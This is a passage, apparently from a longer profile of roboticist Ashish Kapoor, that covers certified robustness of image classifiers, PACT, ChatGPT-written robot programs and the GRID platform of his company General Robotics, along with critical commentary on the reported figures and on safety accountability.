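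The denoiser worked better when the researchers trained it so that the classifier gave the cleaned copy the same label as the original, rather than training it only to restore the original picture. The cleaned pictures had odd artefacts, but the certificates were better. When the researchers could not see the classifier's inner workings, they trained the denoiser using other, similar classifiers.

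They tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, using a common classifier called ResNet-50. The table gives the share of images it classified correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

| Radius | No denoiser | Denoiser, classifier hidden | Denoiser, classifier known | Classifier retrained on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
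| 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 29% |

Hiding the classifier's internals lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, which is the most useful result for anyone who rents a classifier. Retraining the classifier still worked much better, especially at larger radii.

Salman and colleagues also applied the method to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. The denoiser improved the certified accuracy of all four, although the researchers had no access to the underlying models. To save money, they used only 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each. More copies would have allowed them to certify robustness to larger changes in an image, because even when all 100 copies receive the same label, the true probability of that label remains somewhat uncertain.

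In *Unadversarial Examples*, Kapoor, Salman and colleagues at Microsoft and MIT designed patterns to put on objects so that classifiers would recognise the objects more reliably, rather than defending a classifier against misleading patterns.

### What a certificate covers

Certified accuracy has since risen. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, credit Salman and colleagues with the idea of putting a denoiser before the classifier. By 2022 other researchers had replaced the custom-made denoiser with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. This reached 62% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, or 68% after fine-tuning the classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes and reached 74%, with 64% at radius 1.0 and 29% at 3.0. They tested only 100 images,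 so the 74% could be off by about nine points either way. Their classifier was also much newer than ResNet-50, and fine-tuning it loses the original method's advantage of leaving the classifier unchanged.

Certifying a picture still takes a lot of computing. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use 2,000 runs of the classifier per image as a typical figure. For a robot camera taking 30 pictures a second, that would be 60,000 runs a second. They propose a check that needs only 51 runs per image, but it certifies 56% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.14, against 70% for the full method. Its guarantee also applies only on average. It limits how often the check approves a picture whose label an attacker has changed, but gives no assurance about any particular picture. The guarantee holds only if the original pictures resemble those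 used to set up the check, which is hard to ensure for a drone that flies somewhere new.

*LipNeXt* (2026) instead offers guarantees that don't depend on random sampling, for models with billions of parameters. It gives the rate of false certificates in randomized smoothing as typically below 0.1%, but describes even that as too high where security is critical.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a valid certificate shows only that similar images get the same label, not that the label is right. If an attacker has already altered an image, the wrong answer may be certified. They worry that words such as "guaranteed" will lead users to drop other protections. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) adds that certified accuracy for one kind of small change does not generally carry over to other kinds, or to images very unlike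 the training data. This matters a great deal for robots, because fog, glare and dirt on the lens are much more common than attackers and alter an image far more than these certificates cover.

### What Kapoor said about safe machines

In the 2018 podcast, Kapoor's main idea was that a robot should be able to detect when its perception may be failing. A drone might fly fast when it has high confidence in its reading of its surroundings and slow down in rain or haze. He also wanted robots to simulate the possible results of an action before choosing between a bold move and a safe one. His work with Sadigh follows the same principle in leaving a larger margin for an uncertain wall. This approach works less well when a program has high confidence in a wrong answer, as classifiers often do with adversarial examples.

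In a November 2019 podcast, Kapoor told Microsoft Research that his group was building policies, or rules by which a program chooses actions, that were "optimal in the worst case". Four years earlier, he and Sadigh had rejected planning for the worst case as too conservative, since a car that allowed for every possible move by other drivers might never leave a junction. The two positions are compatible if "worst case" means the worst within a stated limit, as it does for a certified radius, but Kapoor did not explain in the podcast which cases he would include.

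Kapoor took aviation as his model in both interviews. He said in 2018 that flying was dangerous a hundred years ago, and that people made it safe through protocols and processes as well as better machines. He had been through certification and flight testing with his own aeroplane. The comparison is a good argument for testing and for learning from accidents. It's less reassuring about control over who builds the machines because, as he said in 2019, anyone with some engineering skill can find plans for an autonomous system online and build one quickly.

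His concern about regulation changed between the two interviews. In 2018 he already thought the law might fall behind the technology, but his worry was that lawmakers would then react hastily and stifle innovation. In 2019 the delay itself worried him, as did the prospect that responsible developers would follow the rules while bad actors ignored them. He said he did not know how to resolve this.

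Kapoor acknowledged in 2018 that people could use AI to do harm, but he attributed much of the fear of AI to poor understanding and called for better education, including for lawmakers. He did not discuss catastrophic risk from advanced AI in the two podcasts, or alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

### Finding a responsible human

In 2019, Kapoor said people should be able to trace every failure of an autonomous system to a responsible human, who can then correct it. A human gives the system its safety specifications, and if it fails because of something they don't cover, he said, the designer is at fault for not having thought of it. He applied the idea to air traffic, where he expected drones and flying taxis to overwhelm human controllers. He said vehicles could broadcast their positions and intentions and avoid one another, like the hundreds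 of pedestrians who cross Tokyo's Shibuya junction at once. He preferred to call this "automated decision-making" rather than autonomy, because he thought a human should remain accountable.

The claim is convincing when the designer could have foreseen the problem. For example, someone who tells a delivery drone to avoid buildings but forgets power lines has made an ordinary mistake. The claim is much less convincing when nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Suppose drones from two companies meet, and both follow their specifications, swerve to the same side and collide. Each designer failed to allow for the other's rule, but may have had no way of knowing about it, so it is hard to say that either was at fault.

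A system can also fail while meeting its specification. If a designer sets ε at 0.05 and the drone hits a ceiling after calculating a 96% chance of avoiding it, the drone has stayed within the allowed risk. The person to question is then whoever accepted the 5% risk, who may be a manager, a customer or a regulator rather than the designer.

Kapoor's principle works better as a rule for fixing failures than as a rule for assigning blame. A company can name someone in advance who must investigate every failure and change the specification, whether or not anyone was careless. Aviation already separates the two. Under international rules, accident investigators work to prevent future accidents and leave blame and liability to others.

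## Scaled Foundations and General Robotics, 2023 to 2026

In his last years at Microsoft, Kapoor looked for ways to reduce the code engineers write by hand for each new robot. His group trained a model on a robot's own experience, and later had ChatGPT write a robot's program while a person checked it. The company he co-founded in 2023 built on the work with ChatGPT.

### Learning from one robot's experience

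A conventional robot has separate programs for finding its position, mapping its surroundings and planning a path, and experts have to design each one. In *PACT* (2022), Bonatti, Vemprala, Kapoor and three colleagues aimed to replace much of this with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

PACT (Perception-Action Causal Transformer) is a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. Such a network usually learns from text by predicting the next word, but PACT learned from a robot's alternating sensor readings and actions. Predicting the next action taught it how to drive, and predicting the next reading taught it how the view changes when the robot moves. The researchers trained it on 5,500 simulated drives of a small lidar-equipped car through an office, then added small networks that used what it had learned to estimate the car's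 position and draw a map.

Pre-training helped most when data was scarce. With only 100 drives to learn from, the pre-trained networks had an average position error of 10.3 metres, against 18.5 metres for a model that learned all its tasks from scratch. With all 5,500 drives, the errors were 3.84 and 4.87 metres. The office measured about 75 by 30 metres, so even the smaller errors would put the car in the wrong room. A network trained from scratch on all the data to estimate only position did better, at 3.08 metres.

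Bonatti and colleagues also tested the model, trained only in simulation, on a real car, which drove up to about 80 metres. They report only the longest runs, so it is hard to tell how often the car crashed early. A larger model did not always drive better, because it took longer to choose each action and the delay could cause a crash.

### ChatGPT as a programmer

In *ChatGPT for Robotics*, Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write programs for robots rather than control their motors. They first wrote a short list of clearly named functions, such as one that flies a drone to a given point, and connected each to the robot's existing software. ChatGPT received the list with a description of the task and combined the functions into a program. A person then read the program or tried it in a simulator, explained any mistakes to ChatGPT in ordinary language, and put the program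 on the robot once it seemed right.

The list of functions was essential. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for a program to make an omelette without supplying any functions, it wrote one that printed sentences about cracking eggs but did not move anything.

One of the tasks was to get a drone in AirSim to a goal without hitting anything:

1. The user gave ChatGPT functions for reading the drone's position and heading, turning it, flying it to a point and measuring the distance to the nearest obstacle straight ahead.
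2. The user asked for a program that would move the drone in small steps, and only with at least 10 metres clear in front. If the way was blocked, the drone should turn until it was clear, take a step in that direction and then face the goal again.
3. ChatGPT wrote a program that pointed the drone at the goal, checked the distance, turned the drone by 30 degrees if necessary and moved it 5 metres.
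4. The user pointed out that the drone did not face the goal again after each step, and ChatGPT added the missing instruction.
5. The user then noticed that the program calculated each step from the direction of the goal instead of the drone's actual heading. A drone that had turned away from a wall would still have flown towards it. ChatGPT corrected this too.

The printed program seems to have another fault, which the user did not mention. If the way is still blocked after the first turn, the program sets the same heading again, so the drone would stay where it was. A simulator trial could reveal this, but someone reading the code might easily miss it.

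Vemprala and colleagues hoped that people without technical training could supervise a robot in this way. The example gives that hope little support, because the user who found the second mistake had to understand how the program calculated a step. The paper also presents only selected conversations and does not report how often ChatGPT succeeded. It clearly warns that language models should not have full control of a robot, especially where safety is critical. Microsoft's February 2023 post, *ChatGPT for Robotics*, likewise told users to analyse the code carefully before running it on a robot. The post's demonstrations included a real drone flying in a zigzag to inspect shelves.

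### A company with three or four founders

The February post listed Kapoor and Sai Vemprala as members of Microsoft's robotics group. By June, the paper listed their affiliation as their new company, Scaled Foundations.

Sources differ on who founded the company. GeekWire and SiliconANGLE (2026), in *General Robotics’ GRID platform engineers itself, cutting robot setup to hours*, name Kapoor, Vemprala and Shuhang Chen, who had all worked on the same team at Microsoft. Vemprala is the chief technology officer. The venture capital firm Bee Partners, on its page *General Robotics*, names only Kapoor and Dinesh Narayanan. The company directory Craft, in its entry *General Robotics*, lists Narayanan as co-founder and chief revenue officer. Notes for a podcast by The Robot Report, which Hernández Dalas (2026) reposted as *Plug-and-Play AI*, give his title as head of commercialization. Narayanan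 was there early, since he co-wrote the company's first paper on its platform in October 2023.

GeekWire reported that at its launch the company had five employees, worked mainly on drones and called its product "ChatGPT for robots". Its first backers were Khosla Ventures and E14 Fund, which has ties to the MIT Media Lab, where Kapoor had studied. In February 2025 Kapoor gave a seminar at Oregon State University, *GRID* (Kapoor, 2025), as chief executive and chief scientist of Scaled Foundations. The company became General Robotics later that year.

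### How GRID works

The platform is called GRID, short for General Robot Intelligence Development. Vemprala, Chen and colleagues (2023) wrote in *GRID* that engineers usually build a robot's software for one machine and one job, and have to redo much of it when either changes. They wanted a collision-avoidance skill written for one robot to be useful on another, even if their sensors differed.

A user gives GRID a description of the task, the robot, its sensors and the functions that control it. GRID produces a program, as ChatGPT had in the earlier work, but the program can also call on a collection of foundation models. One finds objects in a picture, another traces their outlines, a third estimates distances from a single image, and others answer questions about a scene or track points from frame to frame. Vemprala and colleagues call this collection a Foundation Mosaic. They used models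 already trained on ordinary pictures and text because robots produce too little data to train a large model from scratch.

One language model, the "actor", proposes a plan. A second, the "critic", looks for problems, and the actor revises the plan until the critic has no more changes to suggest. The actor then writes the code. If the code fails to run, the error message goes back to the actor. If it runs, GRID tries it in AirGen, a simulator built on AirSim, and reports whether the robot completed its task. The simulator holds the true position of every object, so GRID can compare what the robot detected with what was there.

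Vemprala and colleagues also proposed using the simulator's feedback for training, either as a reward for the language model in reinforcement learning or as a source of correct labels for improving an object detector that performs poorly on aerial views. Their demonstrations used existing models instead, with GPT-4 writing the code.

In one demonstration, GRID used an aerial picture to look for a safe place for a drone to land. One model, which answers questions about images, identified grassy areas. A second outlined the grass, a third estimated depth, and GRID selected the part of the grass that looked flat. The user did nothing after making the request. In another demonstration, the drone landed on a simulated oil rig in snow, fog and poor light. In others, GRID searched for survivors near a wildfire, avoided obstacles using a single camera and planned a flight around a wind turbine.

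These examples show that one platform can combine the same models for quite different jobs. Vemprala and colleagues report no success rates, though, and every flight took place in AirGen, so the examples don't establish how reliably the platform does this. Ground that looks like flat grass in an image may also be a bog or have a cable hanging over it. The paper gives no measurement, such as the time an engineer would need for the same task, to support its claim that GRID "dramatically accelerates" development.

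In the paper, Vemprala and colleagues called the safety of foundation models in robots an open problem, because neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence on inputs unlike their training data. They wrote that larger training sets might help. They cited Kapoor's work with Sadigh on rules that hold with a stated probability as the kind of research GRID could support, but the drone demonstrations had no such guarantee. To limit misuse, they relied on licences that forbid certain uses of the software, though licences can't prevent accidents such as a drone hitting a power line.

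### Separate skills or one large model

Kapoor's company opposes building general-purpose robots around an end-to-end model, a single neural network that turns sensor readings directly into movements. In 2023 Vemprala and colleagues argued that this approach would not scale, because drones, robot arms and wheeled vehicles have different motors, and because it would discard control methods that already work well. The company's Khosla Ventures profile, *Scaled Foundations*, likewise states that general intelligence comes from combining skills and "not just larger models". It describes the company's approach as interpretable and "built for safety-critical use", but does not name a safety standard that it meets.

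Separate skills make it easier to find a fault. If a drone with a modular system flies into a cable, an engineer can check whether the detector missed the cable, the depth model overestimated its distance, or the program failed to respond to a correct warning, and then replace only the part that failed. An end-to-end model may have no intermediate results to check. The modular design therefore fits Kapoor's view that people should be able to trace every failure to a responsible human.

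However, it does not settle who that human is. Other organisations developed the models GRID used in its demonstrations, so if a detector misses a cable, the fault could lie with the detector's developer, the company that chose it or the customer who flew the drone somewhere unusual. Each skill may also be a neural network that nobody fully understands, so an engineer can learn that the detector failed without learning why.

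Chaining modules also makes a system less reliable. If a task needs five skills in a row and each independently works 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 95% of the time. A module may also discard details that a later one needs. For example, a detector that reports only a box's position leaves out that the box is sagging and needs a gentler grip. An end-to-end model can learn to use such details without anyone having planned for them. Kapoor and his co-authors had raised a related objection in the PACT paper, that hand-designed modules demand too much human expertise.

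Several of the company's rivals have focused on large models. *Amazon-backed Skild AI unveils general-purpose AI model for multi-purpose robots* (Reuters, 2025) describes a model meant to run on nearly any robot, from assembly-line machines to humanoids. A maker of humanoid robots told Sacra, a research firm, that there was no clear way to achieve end-to-end control before 2022, when it became obvious that transformers could learn it. The maker believed that most successful robots of the previous decade were simple machines that worked because people had arranged their surroundings to suit them.

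The main obstacle to this approach is a shortage of data. The robotics company Generalist gave people wearable pincers that record their movements as they do manual work, and collected over half a million hours of data (about 57 years), according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. The 99% figure is impressive, but a robot that folded a box every 30 seconds with that reliability would still fail about once every 50 minutes.

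*The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Skild had hundreds of robots running in factories and a valuation of $14 billion. The 2023 argument that a single network would not scale now looks too strong. The argument about tracing faults still holds, because more training data does not by itself make a network easier to inspect. General Robotics could also benefit if its rivals are right about large models, since GRID can add other developers' models to its library of skills.

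### Automating the engineers' work

GRID originally made robots easier to program, but the company's engineers still did much of the work of connecting and testing each robot and fixing faults. Kapoor told GeekWire that this work had been slow, expensive and impossible to scale. In September 2026 the company announced that GRID now did much of this work automatically, a capability it called Auto Engineering. General Robotics (2026) called the platform a system that "continuously improves itself and every robot connected to it". The table gives the company's figures, as SiliconANGLE reported them.

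| Job | Before | With Auto Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a new robot | About a month | As little as 2 hours |
| Add a new AI model to GRID | 3 days | As little as 20 minutes |
| Move a skill to another type of robot | 3 days | At most 1.5 hours |
| Build and deploy an entirely new skill | Not given | As little as 2 days |

When GRID receives a task, it identifies the skills required, chooses models and control methods, and builds simulations to train and test the result. After deployment, it monitors the robot for failures and selects changes to make. It records each robot, task, model and failure in a structured database for use in later jobs, though the company says it keeps customers' data separate.

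Koetsier (2026) adds in *Nvidia-Backed Robot Platform Says AI Wrote 80% Of Its Code* that GRID can start from a short video, reproduce the movement in simulation and generate its own training data. The company told him that a robot's first new task might take a few hours and later ones 10 to 15 minutes. These times are much shorter than the two days in the table, perhaps because the tasks build on skills GRID already has.

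Koetsier also reports that the company had cut set-up time by 99.7%. That figure is right if a month means 720 hours, including nights and weekends, but it compares the fastest new set-up with a typical old one. A customer would need to know how long set-up usually takes now and how often a robot fails afterwards. GeekWire mentions one test, in which a robot arm poured liquid from a test tube into a beaker and then attempted harder versions of the task, but this was in the company's laboratory, which is much more orderly than a factory.

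A large reduction is still plausible, given how much software AI now writes, but the human supervisor's role changes. In *ChatGPT for Robotics*, a person approved each program before it reached a robot. Auto Engineering runs continuously across all connected robots, and neither GeekWire nor SiliconANGLE reports who approves a change, or whether anyone has to. Kapoor described the system as a way to "magnify and accelerate each engineer's capability", which suggests that engineers remain involved. But an engineer who oversees more changes has less time to check each one, and even the short drone program from 2023 contained mistakes that were easy to overlook.

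### The business in 2026

In September 2026 Kapoor was chief executive of a company with about 50 employees, most of them engineers. GeekWire put its total funding at nearly $34 million. Construct Capital led the latest round, in April, which PitchBook, a financial data firm, estimated at $25 million. Khosla Ventures, Accenture Ventures, Nvidia and Valo Ventures also took part. By comparison, Physical Intelligence, which develops foundation models for robots, had raised more than $2 billion. This gap may help explain why modular skills appeal to a small company, which can use models that others have paid to train.

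Nvidia is both an investor in General Robotics and a potential competitor. GRID includes Nvidia's simulation software, Isaac Sim, but Nvidia is also developing its own robot models and deployment tools. General Robotics works with the robot makers Fanuc America, which has authorised it to install Fanuc's robots for customers, and Galaxea Dynamics of China.

Kapoor told GeekWire that the company had about a dozen customers, all large organisations in manufacturing, logistics, energy and defence, and revenue in the millions of dollars. GeekWire names only one customer, HTX, the science and technology agency of Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, which had worked with the company for about a year and a half. GeekWire does not report how the defence customers use GRID.

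Kapoor claimed that he had spoken with 150 large enterprises that had each spent more than $100 million on robotic equipment, and that none had robots in production deployment, according to *One Brain, Infinite Robots*, ScaleApp's notes for a podcast interview. Their combined spending would exceed $15 billion.

Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because car factories have used conventional robot arms for decades. Kapoor may have meant robots that adapt to their surroundings, but the notes do not define the term. Even by that definition, Skild's hundreds of factory robots suggest that some companies have moved past trials. The 150 enterprises may also be unrepresentative, since companies whose robots already work well have less reason to talk to a start-up that offers to fix them.

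A weaker version of the claim is more credible. Saman Farid, chief executive of Formic, which rents robots to factories, called a capable robot and a productive one "two very different challenges" in *Formic raises $50M to move factory robots beyond single tasks* (Dina, 2026). Even people who disagree about how to build robots seem to share this view. Hans Peter Brondmo, former head of Google's Everyday Robots project, said in General Robotics' September announcement that robotics would have no "single ChatGPT moment" and would advance one deployment at a time. Skild's co-founder Abhinav Gupta expects the same gradual progress, according to Tutova.
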